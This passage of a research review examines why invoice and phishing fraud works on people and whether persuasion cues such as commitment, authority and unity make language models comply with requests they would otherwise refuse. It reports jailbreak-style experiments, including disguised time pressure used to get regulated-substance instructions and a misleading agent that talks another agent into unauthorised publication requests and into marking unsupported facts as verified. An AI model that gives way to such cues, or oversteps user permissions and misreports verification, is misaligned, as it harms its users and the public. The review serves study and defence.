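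The same is true outside companies. In August 2025, according to the FBI, a group of home buyers about to complete their purchase wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email from someone impersonating their attorneys. The email came when a genuine one would have, and people closing on a house expect to send a very large sum to an account they have never used, on instructions from a professional they may have met only once or twice.

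Kroll investigates hundreds of these cases a year. Its *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* attributes their success to routine business processes, trusted relationships and predictable behaviour rather than technical skill. The cases above fit that explanation. But investigators mostly see frauds that at least partly succeeded. To show that fitting the routine helped these frauds succeed, Kroll would need to compare them with similar emails that employees rejected.

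This account also helps explain why general trust did not distinguish victims from non-victims in the surveys of individuals. Cross and Gillett (2020), in *Exploiting trust for financial gain*, describe business email compromise as the exploitation of trusted relationships. A clerk may be suspicious of people in general but trust a supplier who has sent correct invoices for years.

Paying without asking questions is also the right thing to do nearly every time. In the data of Cidon and colleagues, fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack of this kind. At that rate, a clerk who receives 100 emails a day, 250 days a year, would see at most one attack every two years. If the clerk queried 1% of honest emails, that would mean about 500 unnecessary queries for each attack. An accounts clerk probably receives more attacks than the average employee, but even at ten times the rate there would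 be about 50 unnecessary queries for each attack. An office could easily come to regard questions about payments as a nuisance.

### Which employees and firms are at risk

*A review of organization-oriented phishing research* summarises some risk factors for phishing at work. Several studies, including a large simulation in financial organisations and a field experiment at a university and a consultancy, found that new employees, especially those in their first year, were more vulnerable than longer-serving colleagues. Employees with managerial duties tended to be more cautious. People whose jobs involve a shared inbox were exposed to more potential phishing.

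The review also found that strong belief in a company's security measures may lower employees' sense of risk. In one study it covered, the bank IT staff interviewed assumed that their security protocols would prevent an attack or quickly resolve it.

These findings may not carry over to invoice fraud. A new employee doesn't yet know what a normal request looks like, which makes a slightly odd phishing email harder to spot. But when a request looks normal, an experienced clerk who has paid the supplier many times might be more likely than a new one to pay it without checking. Testing this would require comparing new and experienced staff on false invoices.

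Official warnings emphasize hierarchy more than the evidence justifies. Almutairi and colleagues reasonably claim that authority discourages checking, but they don't measure how much. Maulidi (2024), in *A Case of High Power Distance*, interviewed senior officials in Indonesian local government and concluded that obedience to authority helps explain why subordinates take part in fraud. Those subordinates were obeying real superiors, whereas a clerk who pays a fraudulent request is obeying an impostor. Still, if some employees will join a fraud because their boss wants it, others will presumably make an ordinary-looking payment for the same reason.

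Workload is another plausible factor, since calling to verify a request takes longer than approving it. But researchers can't check this with the complaint records. Those that Simpson and Moore used contain dates, amounts and locations, but not the type of company or how busy the employee was.

Simpson and Moore note that some victims may not report this fraud because they fear damage to their reputation, and that larger, more sophisticated companies may be more likely to know where to report it. They expect the effect of reputation to be limited, because the FBI doesn't publish company names. Kroll thinks the true losses are probably much higher than the reported $3 billion. Cross and Gillett complained in 2020 that there was little academic research on this crime, and much of the later work concerns software for detecting it.

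Interviews with employees who paid would help most with questions about hierarchy and workload. The review by Almutairi and colleagues describes two interview studies, but each relied on an imprisoned offender. An offender can explain how the gang chose a company and what it sent, but can only guess why the clerk didn't call to verify the request. Company case studies are closer to the victim's side, but each covers one incident. An example is Buo's (2020) study of Caterpillar's UK affiliate Unatrac in *An application of cyberpsychology in Business Email Compromise (BEC)*.

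### Call-backs, second approvals and holds

Besides verifying changed bank details, companies should phone the requester before acting on any emailed payment request and consider having two people approve transfers, according to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*. To interrupt the fraud at another point, a firm can also wait several days before sending money to a new account.

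A call-back exposes a fraudulent change of account number, however convincing the email was, because the clerk phones the supplier and learns that the supplier has not changed banks. This works only if the clerk makes the call and uses the number already on file. A call or video meeting started by the supposed executive does not verify the request, as the deepfake cases show.

A second approval is most useful against executive impersonation, where the thief pressures one person and asks for secrecy. How much it helps depends on whether the second person checks independently. If two employees would each miss half of all false requests, a quarter get through when they check independently, but half get through when the second signs whatever the first has signed. Even two careful people can both be fooled if they look at the same forged invoice and neither calls the supplier.

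A hold gives the firm time, before it pays, to write to the supplier at the old address and ask whether the change of bank details is genuine. The hold does not detect fraud by itself, and it also delays payment to suppliers who really have changed banks.

Procedures such as spoken confirmation and multiple sign-offs have much less evidence behind them than email filters do. Of the 30 studies that Almutairi and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt only with technology and 7 included people or processes. Cidon and colleagues reported that 98.2% of the emails their filter flagged were real attacks, and that it wrongly flagged about one email in 5.3 million. For spoken confirmation and multiple sign-offs, Almutairi and colleagues list expected benefits and drawbacks, such as slower payments, but no measured reduction in fraud. Complaint data can't fill this gap, because a firm that avoids a loss when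 its clerk calls to confirm a request has little reason to file a complaint.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether manual checks prevent these losses. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account that had received the Missouri buyer's money a month earlier. Only because of the earlier freeze did the receiving bank ask the city's bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the transfer, which saved the money. Toyota Boshoku, a Toyota subsidiary, lost about $37 million in 2019 after criminals deceived its employees, and Almutairi and colleagues blame the firm's over-reliance on manual payment verification.

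The argument for call-backs therefore rests mainly on how the fraud works. If the clerk calls the real supplier about every change, the call exposes a false account number even when the clerk suspects nothing. A rule to call only when something seems wrong will miss the frauds that look most routine. Calling every time need not take much work. A firm with 200 suppliers, 5% of which change banks in a year, would make ten calls.

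## Which persuasion tactics work on people, and does it depend on who is targeted?

Business email compromise often succeeds with little more than a familiar name and some urgency, but other frauds apply more pressure. Some researchers count how often fraudsters use each tactic, while others compare messages with and without a given tactic to measure its effect.

### What fraudsters put in their messages

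*Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) coded 200 phishing emails and found claimed authority in 116 and scarcity in 68. Social proof took up about 1% of the text, too little to support any conclusion. *Lumen* (2021), which describes software that detects influence in text, cites a count by Akbar that also found authority most common, followed by scarcity. *The Persuasive Phish* reports that commitment and scarcity became more common between 2010 and 2015, while reciprocity and social proof became rarer.

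Authority is common in phishing emails. But according to *Lumen*, it drew the lowest response and liking the highest in an experiment by Wright and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to more than 2,000 people. To explain this mismatch, Sommestad and Karlzén (2019), in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, suggest that either real phishers write their emails badly or researchers have failed to imitate authority well. Authority may also be common mainly because a phishing email needs a sender. A bank or an IT department is an obvious choice, and the coders in *Persuasion and Phishing* counted a well-known organisation as a sign of authority.

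### Principles drawn from street scams

Cialdini's principles come from ordinary selling, fundraising and negotiation. In 2011 Frank Stajano, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a presenter of the BBC series *The Real Hustle*, derived seven principles from fraud instead. They used the classic cons that Wilson's team had played on members of the public in the series.

Three of the seven principles largely repeat Cialdini's. Social compliance is obedience to authority, the herd principle is social proof, and time pressure is close to scarcity. A fourth, kindness, is people's willingness to help a stranger. The new ones are distraction, dishonesty, and need and greed. A distracted target is absorbed in one thing and misses what the fraudster is doing elsewhere. Dishonesty means the victim has joined in something shady, such as buying goods that seem to be stolen, and so can't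 easily go to the police. Need and greed means a fraudster who knows what someone badly wants can use it against them.

Need and greed describes the victim as much as the message, so it implies that the best tactic depends on the target. This fits what DeLiema, Li and colleagues found among people short of money. Much of the effect of dishonesty comes after the victim has complied, by keeping the victim from reporting the fraud, so an experiment that counts clicks would miss that effect.

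A con on television shows that a trick can work on somebody, but there is no matched version without the trick to compare it with. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a phishing experiment that is the nearest thing to a controlled test of distraction. It tried several techniques from financial deception and found support for decoying (drawing attention to something irrelevant), but not for hiding facts in small print or inventing transactions.

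### How much a tactic adds

Sommestad and Karlzén combined 48 papers on field experiments, in which researchers send fake phishing emails to people who don't know about the test. On average 21% of recipients fell for them. To see what made a difference, the meta-analysis compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change to the email | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Paired comparisons |
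|---|---|---|---|
| A more successful story | 5.9 | 4.3–7.9 | 39 |
| An established tactic, such as authority or urgency | 2.6 | 1.8–3.7 | 8 |
| Better adaptation to the recipients | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 | 13 |

A relative risk of 2.6 means that people were 2.6 times as likely to comply. This is the best single estimate of how well persuasion tactics work on people, but it comes from only two studies and combines different tactics, so it can't be used to rank them.

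The ratio of 5.9 for the story is inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which story was "better" after seeing the results, so it could never fall below one. But chance can't explain the gap in a study of students, where 0.3% fell for a credit card scam and 37% fell for a message about course registration.

Comparisons within a study matter because raw averages can be misleading. Across all the experiments, 36% of recipients fell for emails from apparent strangers, while only 20% fell for emails from apparently trusted senders. But in an experiment that compared the two directly, 72% fell for a message that seemed to come from a friend and 16% fell for one from a stranger.

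A scammer's story seems to be most persuasive when it matches what the recipient is already doing. In one study in the meta-analysis, people who really had missed a call found a fake missed-call notice more believable than people who hadn't. A false invoice for a real debt has the same advantage. NIST's Phish Scale scores an email on its visible warning signs and on how well its premise fits the recipients' work. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, found that the scores closely matched click rates at a university.

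### Conflicting rankings

Researchers who compare persuasion principles have reached different conclusions about which works best. Wright and colleagues found that authority was the weakest. In *Breaching the Human Firewall* (2015), Butavicius and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which people judged how safe it was to click on links in emails that used authority, scarcity or social proof. Authority was the most effective at making a link seem safe. De Bona and Paci found that urgency deceived more employees than authority did, according to *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024).

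The gaps between tactics can also be small. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, 10.3% fell for the liking email and 9.1% for the scarcity email. Chance could easily produce a difference that size even if 1,000 people had received each email.

A more basic problem is that researchers can't test a principle such as authority on its own. They have to send a particular email that expresses it, so any comparison of principles is also a comparison of emails. The effect of a principle also depends on the email's story. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility, points out that authority makes more sense in a message about a password change than in an advertisement. A researcher who chose the password story would probably rank authority higher than one who chose the advertisement.

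Some combinations of tactics backfire. Lawson and colleagues asked people to sort emails into phishing and legitimate ones. Emails that combined authority and scarcity aroused the most suspicion, whether they were phishing or legitimate. This suggests people were applying the rule "official and urgent means fraud" rather than getting better at telling the two kinds apart. People who know they are looking for phishing will remember this rule, while a busy employee may not. However, Butavicius and colleagues also asked for judgements in a laboratory and found that authority made people less suspicious, so the artificial setting can't explain both results.

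### Ten features in a hospital

*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports the most detailed field experiment. In January 2024, 7,041 staff at a German university hospital each received one of 12 phishing emails, assigned at random. The emails varied ten features in a pattern that let the researchers estimate each one's effect without writing every combination. On average, 26% of staff clicked through to a fake login page, typed something and pressed the button, and the rate for individual emails ranged from 18% to 40%.

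The table shows how many percentage points some of the features added. An asterisk marks an effect that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Feature | All staff | Medical | Nursing and functional | Administration and IT | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of loss instead of promise of gain | 6.7* | 1.4 | 6.8* | 8.6* | 7.4* |
| Urgent wording | 2.9* | 7.8* | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
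| Formal closing with real contact details | 2.9* | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 7.4* |
| Greeting by name | 2.2 | 1.8 | 6.2* | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| Internal sender address | 0.2 | 2.9 | −1.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Alarming words | −1.6 | −3.8 | 2.8 | −6.3 | −3.5 |
| Payroll story instead of email account story | 5.5* | 9.8* | 3.7 | 2.3 | 8.1* |
| Morning instead of afternoon | 5.6* | 13.5* | 0.9 | 2.4 | 10.3* |

In an experiment by Tolsdorf and colleagues, sending the email in the morning had a larger effect than urgent wording or a formal closing. They write that their results support authority, scarcity and liking as tactics. That seems fair for scarcity, if a threatened loss of access counts as scarcity. The only evidence for authority was the formal closing, which had an effect of 2.9 points, since an internal address made no difference. Greeting recipients by name, their test of liking, had no significant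 effect overall. Alarming words had no effect, perhaps because staff already treat them as a warning sign. The experiment did not test social proof.

These effects are much smaller than the 2.6-fold increase in the meta-analysis. Replacing a promised gain with a threatened loss raised compliance by a little over a quarter. The effects were probably smaller partly because every email in the hospital already had a plausible story about payroll or an email account, so the tactic could add less.

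In the columns for the separate groups, urgency worked best on medical staff and a threat of loss worked best on nurses, but these differences between groups may be due to chance. Going by the group sizes, the largest differences for the persuasion tactics are only two to three standard errors. There are 36 possible comparisons between pairs of groups across the six tactics, so chance alone would be expected to produce one or two differences beyond two standard errors. The evidence is stronger for time of day, where the effect differs between medical and nursing staff by about four standard errors, which chance is very unlikely to produce.

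The design is another reason for caution, because with ten features and only 12 emails, an interaction between two features can look like the effect of a third. The hospital data make it plausible that a person's job affects which tactic works, but they don't establish which tactic works for which job.

### Older and younger targets

*Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks* (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017) is the study most often cited for a link between people's age and the tactics that work on them. The participants were 100 people aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89. Each participant received one simulated spear-phishing email, a fake message tailored to its target, every day for 21 days, and a browser plugin recorded whether they clicked the link. Each email paired a persuasion principle with a topic such as health, finance or the law.

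Younger people were most susceptible to scarcity and older people to reciprocity, while authority worked on both groups. Secondhand accounts differ on the results for older people. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a set of course slides on the study by Merrill (2018), lists scarcity as the second most effective tactic for them. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a paper on phishing training, describes an age study, apparently the same one, in which older people were more susceptible to liking and reciprocity.

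The experiment recorded so few clicks that a handful more or fewer could change the order of the principles. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (Lin et al., 2019), the full report of the experiment, reports that 43% of participants (68 people) clicked at least once. Oliveira and colleagues report that 12% (19 people) clicked more than once, so about 49 people clicked exactly once. If the other 19 averaged three clicks each, the study recorded about 106 clicks on more than 3,300 emails. That is an average of fewer than nine clicks for each combination of the six principles and two age groups.

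Older women in the experiment clicked most, although the interaction between age and gender was only just significant (p = 0.04). Younger people clicked less over the three weeks, but older people did not. Emails about legal matters worked best in both age groups, so topic mattered in much the same way for young and old.

Lin and colleagues used the same 158 people, so their paper doesn't replicate the earlier one. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants and the same set of principles. Several related studies test parts of the idea:

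- Lukins, Chitare and colleagues, in *When Trust Overrides Caution*, sent people a tailored message that seemed to come from someone they knew. Of 20 people aged 18 to 25, 65% entered their details, compared with 90% of 21 people aged 65 or over. In a sample this small, the difference falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.07). Everyone received the same kind of lure, so the study can't show whether older people respond to a different one.
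- One theory of ageing holds that older people pay more attention to good news, so promised benefits should work better on them. Nolte and colleagues designed their COVID-19 study to test this, and the older people in it saw fewer benefits, not more.
- In *Users’ Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems*, a study outside fraud, people rated how strongly six principles influenced them. Reciprocity came first in every age group. The orders for people aged 16 to 25 and 36 to 45 were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the oldest group included everyone over 45, so the study says little about people in their seventies.
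- *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, also outside fraud, found that impulsive people swayed older adults more than young adults. This might make social proof more effective on older people, but in the phishing experiment it was reciprocity that stood out.

The answer may also depend on which stage of the attack researchers measure. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites work in which younger people were more susceptible when receiving and opening emails, and older people at later stages, such as visiting the fake site. A tactic that gets young people to open an email could therefore look more effective than one that gets older people to enter a password if a study counts opened emails, but less effective if it counts entered passwords.

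Interactions with other characteristics have no better support. Researchers have studied which tactic works on whom far less than they have studied who is gullible. Sommestad and Karlzén found that, of 140 statistical tests in the field experiments, 116 concerned the recipient alone and only 14 concerned interactions. Most of the 116 showed nothing significant. Half of the 14 concerned personalisation. Five tested whether national culture changed the effect of the recipient's other characteristics, and none confirmed it.

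### Questionnaires about persuadability

If different tactics work on different people, a questionnaire might predict which tactics will work on whom. David Modic and colleagues (2018) built a 54-item susceptibility-to-persuasion scale with ten subscales, including self-control, social influence and the need for consistency. Someone who scores high on social influence, for example, should be easy to persuade with social proof.

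There is little evidence that scores on persuasion scales predict who complies with real fraud. In a study described by Shang and colleagues, James and colleagues gave a persuasion scale to 639 older adults without dementia. People with higher scores tended to be older and to have weaker cognition, lower wellbeing and lower literacy. The study links the scores to suspected risk factors, but it doesn't show that high scorers lose more money or respond to one tactic more than another.

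When researchers have compared people's answers with their behaviour, the two have matched poorly. In the meta-analysis, performance on written phishing scenarios was related to falling for a real test email in only one of three tests. In the experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, younger people rated themselves more likely to click than older people did (2.30 against 1.96 on a five-point scale), but older women clicked most. People may not know what persuades them, or may not want to admit it.

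The experiment by Lawson and colleagues comes closer to testing whether tactics work differently on different people, because it combined a personality questionnaire with the email-sorting task. More extroverted people were more susceptible to commitment, to liking, and to authority combined with commitment. A fraudster could use this only if the pattern also held outside the laboratory, where people aren't looking for phishing.

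### The evidence for each tactic

Research on people has not produced a stable ranking of tactics to compare with a ranking for agents. The table therefore gives the strength of the evidence for each tactic and does not rank them by effect. Most phishing studies use Cialdini's older list of six principles, which leaves out unity.

| Tactic | Evidence that it raises compliance | Groups for whom the effect may differ |
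|---|---|---|
| Authority | Contradictory: best of three in a laboratory test, worst in a large field test, small effects at most in the hospital | None established; it worked on both age groups |
| Scarcity and time pressure | Moderate: urgency beat authority among employees and added 2.9 points in the hospital | Younger people; medical staff |
| Threat of loss | Moderate: 6.7 points more than a promised gain, in one large experiment | Little effect on medical staff |
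| Liking | Moderate: best in a large field test, but greeting by name had no clear overall effect | Extroverts in a laboratory task; nursing staff, for greeting by name |
| Reciprocity | Weak: few field tests | Older people, in one small study |
| Commitment | Weak: few field tests | Extroverts in a laboratory task |
| Social proof | Weak: few field tests, and rare in real phishing | None established |
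| Unity | No direct test, although messages that pose as friends do very well | Unknown |
| Distraction | Weak: support for decoying in one phishing experiment | Unknown |
| Need and greed | Indirect: suggested by complaint data | People short of money |
| Dishonesty | No matched test | Unknown |

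## Does a single persuasion cue change what a language model does?

Researchers can test a single persuasion cue on a language model by adding it to a request, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the answer changes. They can repeat the request thousands of times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the last one. Phishing studies on employees are more limited, because researchers can send each person only a few fake emails before people start to talk.

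### Why the control has to match

If a researcher tests flattery by comparing a flattering request with a plain one, the model's answers could differ because the flattering request is also longer and friendlier. A matched control has about the same length, tone and context, and lacks only the persuasion principle being tested.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, adding a persuasion principle raised compliance from 33% to 72%. But even in the control prompts, which used no persuasion principle, compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, depending on the sentences around it.

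The rate was 0.7% for the bare request and 99.9% for the liking control, which praised humans instead of the model. When the prompt praised the model, the rate was 99.6%. Flattery therefore produced no gain over the matched control, although a comparison with the bare request would have suggested a gain of almost 99 points.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the model is old. They also depended on the requests, as the average effect fell from 39 points to 28 when the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs.

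### Seven principles on three reasoning models

In 2026 Meincke and colleagues ran a stricter version on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that reason in text before they answer. Every request was for instructions for making a regulated substance. The researchers tested candidate substances first and chose six for which the models sometimes gave instructions and sometimes refused. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total.

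Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. When partial instructions are counted as compliance, the compliance rate rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% in those with a persuasion principle. The last column of the table shows the rate with the cue divided by the control rate.

| Principle | What the cue changed | Control | With the cue | Ratio |
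|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 1.8 |
| Unity | A relative asked instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Social proof | The prompt added that others commonly look into the same thing | 57% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asked instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | Technical data in the request implied an approaching shutdown | 54% | 63% | 1.2 |
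| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations instead of just mentioning them | 19% | 26% | 1.4 |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out notes by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 1.3 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models were reasoning in every conversation, so reasoning doesn't make them immune. But the study didn't test them with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell whether it helps them resist. The average effect was 16 points, less than half the effect in the 2025 study. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the requests were also different, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the models.

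Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the principles, and the table supports this warning because the order depends on how we compare each principle with its control. Commitment ranks first if we subtract the control rate, but if we divide by it, unity ranks first and social proof falls from third place to fifth.

The controls also differ in how much they remove. The authority control closely matches its treatment. Both prompts mention the famous scientist, who merely stands nearby in the control, so the name alone can't explain the difference. The reciprocity control still includes a smaller favour, so the 7 points measure the effect of extra effort, not of a favour as such. The commitment control has no earlier exchange, so the treatment adds both a previous conversation and an act of compliance.

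The effect of a persuasion cue also varies widely around the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that for one steroid the unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, a rise of 60 points compared with the average of 22.

Meincke and Shapiro told Eric Dolan that newer models often detect an obvious tactic and then comply much less (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). They therefore hid the time pressure in a list of dull technical details. The 9-point scarcity effect comes from this disguised version, and a blunt deadline of the kind common in phishing emails might have had no effect or a negative one. They gave no figures for the failed attempts. People can react similarly. In the sorting experiment by Lawson and colleagues, emails that combined authority and scarcity aroused the most suspicion.

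### An agent with an earlier agreement

Writing out instructions in a chat is different from taking an action with a tool. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B, as an agent that prepares a short briefing with the help of other agents. In the commitment test, another agent, which Boots had instructed to mislead, asks for the briefing to be published even though the user has not approved it.

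Boots compared 60 matched pairs of conversations. In each conversation, the agent first agreed only to prepare the briefing with citations and get the evidence reviewed, and later received a request for publication. The two versions in each pair had the same agreement, facts, permissions and request, but in one version the misleading agent also gave the agreement as a reason to go ahead.

The agent made an unauthorised request to publish in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) without this appeal and in 58 (96.7%) with it. In 32 pairs, the agent made the request only when the appeal was present, and in no pair did the reverse happen, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The agent's conclusions about the facts were correct and properly supported in both versions, so its error was about what the user had permitted. Software outside the model blocked every publication, so the figures count attempts.

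Some of the 53-point difference could come from caution in the control or repetition in the treatment. In the example that Boots prints, the control includes a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal on its merits, which mildly encourages caution. The appeal replaces that sentence and mentions external release again. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have changed the request's relevance or its force as an instruction, and suggests testing several paraphrases and controls of equal length.

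### Floors and ceilings

Boots also tested authority by having the misleading agent claim an official role, such as coordinator of the checking process. The claim made no difference to either outcome:

| Outcome | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent marks a fact as verified although the evidence is missing | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Agent requests an unauthorised release | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

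Authority may still affect this model, even though these results don't show it. The rate of unauthorised requests was already 100%, so no cue could have increased it (a ceiling effect). False verifications were so rare that even a cue with a real effect would leave their rate close to zero (a floor effect).

Suppose a cue triples the odds of compliance. If the rate without the cue is 50%, it rises to 75%, which is easy to detect. A rate of 1% rises to 2.9%, which adds only about one case in a sample of 60. A rate of 99% rises to 99.7%, a change too small to notice in a sample of that size.

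One of the two null results is more informative than the other, however. If the cases are independent, zero false verifications in 60 cases makes a true rate above about 5% unlikely, so the authority claim probably had no large effect on verification in this set-up. The result at 100% provides no information about the effect of authority, but it does show that the agent was bad at respecting the user's permissions even without the claim.

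Cues of different strength can also look alike if they all work almost every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which mainly tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found six sales cues with this pattern. When two products had the same price, models chose the one with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of the six. But the price increase needed to cancel a cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

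When Meincke and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiment on GPT-4o, 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle were at the ceiling and 10 were at the floor. In the rest, compliance rose from 23% to 33%. They presumably chose borderline substances for the 2026 study to avoid these limits and make effects easier to see. The 16-point average therefore applies to requests that models sometimes grant anyway. The same cues would probably add fewer points on requests that models almost always refuse.

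### The agent with no earlier agreement

Boots ran two more conditions, which make the commitment result harder to interpret:

| What came before the request to publish | Unauthorised requests |
|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 60 of 60 |
| An acknowledgement only | 4 of 60 |
| An agreement to do the limited job | 26 of 60 |
| The same agreement, which the other agent then invokes | 58 of 60 |

The commitment principle predicts more compliance after a small agreement than without one. Here, however, the agent made the unauthorised request every time when it had agreed to nothing, but 43% of the time when it had agreed to the limited job. Invoking that agreement brought the rate back to almost 100%.

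One possible explanation is that the agreement reminded the model of limits, since it included promises to get a separate review and to mark claims as uncertain when evidence was missing. The appeal may have cancelled this reminder by presenting the agreement as support for publication. Boots cautions that the condition with no earlier exchange changes the whole preceding conversation, so it can't isolate the effect of agreeing.

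After an acknowledgement, none of the 60 agents completed the required research and checking, and 38 marked unsupported facts as verified, so the low count of 4 out of 60 does not reflect good security.

The two studies of commitment therefore measured different things. Meincke and colleagues added an earlier act of compliance without explicitly appealing to it, while Boots kept the earlier agreement in both versions and added an explicit appeal to it. Both changes increased compliance, but the studies don't confirm each other in the way readers might expect from two results labelled "commitment".

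### Why would a social cue affect a model?

Meincke and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn human social patterns from text and from later training on human ratings. A language model writes an answer by estimating which words are likely to come next. If praise followed by a request usually precedes agreement in the training text, then adding praise to a request makes the model more likely to agree. In their 2025 paper, they propose a similar pattern for each persuasion principle, such as a statement that many people use something, followed by a recommendation.

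All seven principles worked on models from three companies, which fits this explanation. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey of people in favour of it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. They published no numbers for this, but we would expect it if models learned from text in which people follow other people.

The explanation can fit almost any result. Meincke and Shapiro also call it humanlike when a model detects a tactic and refuses. If both more and less compliance count as humanlike, the explanation needs to predict when each will happen.

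A rival explanation is that the cue changes the apparent context of the request. A relative or a famous scientist may seem less likely than a stranger to have a criminal purpose, and a topic that students often research sounds like coursework. The model could then be helping more readily because of a reasonable inference from the prompt, without any social pressure.

The table of seven principles gives this idea some support. Praise, handwritten notes and an approaching shutdown reveal almost nothing about why someone wants the instructions, and these three cues had the smallest effects in percentage points. But their effects weren't zero, which is hard to explain by context alone. The pattern may also be a coincidence, because each principle was expressed in only one way.

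*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides better evidence that the apparent speaker matters. Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer, and varied only the source of the endorsement. In seven of the models, a note citing a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers. More hesitant wording had less effect, and in the tests on open models, a factual note in the same format overturned at most 2.9%.

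Kumar and Chopra then found a pattern of internal activity in three of the open models that differed between endorsements from a source and endorsements from the user. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for user endorsements, without changing the text, removed 55–61% of the difference in compliance between the two. This suggests that the models' answers depend on an internal representation of who made the claim. It doesn't rule out the social-pattern explanation, because deferring to experts would also require representing who the expert is.

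Another possible explanation for the effect of commitment is that the model simply continues the transcript. If the conversation already contains an answer to a similar request, another answer is the most natural continuation. This can't explain the effect of mentioning a relative or a scientist in a single message. Nor can it explain the difference Boots found, because both versions contained the same earlier agreement. But it could explain the largest effect in the study by Meincke and colleagues.

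Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how earlier turns affect compliance in nine models in August 2026. The final request always asked for a critical opinion about a real type of institution. Compliance fell on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%, whereas its rate of not refusing rose from 32.7% to 65.8% in the commitment test by Meincke and colleagues. A helpful earlier answer is therefore not enough to increase compliance. The earlier request probably has to be of the same kind as the final one, as both commitment and continuation would predict.

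Jordan's main experiment reversed the order, so that the model first refused an extreme request and then received a milder version. With people this technique, called door-in-the-face, raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0% in the original field experiment. Simple continuation predicts the opposite, since one refusal should lead to another. Each prediction was right for some models:

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
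|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with what their earlier refusal covered. A model that has refused to rank every institution as a matter of objective fact can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself. All nine models complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, which fits this idea. But it doesn't explain why the overall effect differs so much between models. All of them learned from large amounts of human text, so that can't be the whole explanation, and the differences presumably come from later training.

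### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate commitment from continuation by putting the same earlier answer in every transcript but attributing it to the model in some and to another assistant in others. Attributing the answer to another assistant should weaken the effect if it depends on commitment, but should matter much less if the model is continuing a pattern. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgements, uses two related methods. One restates the model's earlier answer without adding an argument, and the other plants an earlier position in the conversation.

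*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) uses therapy-style interviews to vary the framing of a conversation separately from its history. Wiping the history between questions left the overall results almost unchanged, but the effect varied between models. The same design would show whether a persuasion cue works only after an earlier exchange.

Researchers could test the context explanation by stating the requester's purpose in both prompts and varying whether a relative or a stranger asks. If the cue works by suggesting an innocent purpose, it should lose most of its effect once the purpose is clear. They could test the role of human ratings by comparing the same model before and after it is trained on them. If the cue already works before that stage, at least part of its effect must come from the text the model was trained on.

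### Persuasion by the user and deception by an outsider

In the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, the user persuades the model to break its developer's rule and do what the user wants, and any harm falls on others. In a fraud, an outsider persuades the model, and the user is the victim. A model that gives in to its user too easily may still treat a stranger's email with suspicion, particularly if its developer has trained it to put the user's instructions above anything in the material it reads.

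But the difference could also make fraud easier. Kumar and Chopra found that an endorsement from a supposedly verified source influenced most of their models more than one from a user who claimed to be an expert. Training a model to resist a mistaken user may therefore leave it exposed to a false document, such as a fraudulent invoice.

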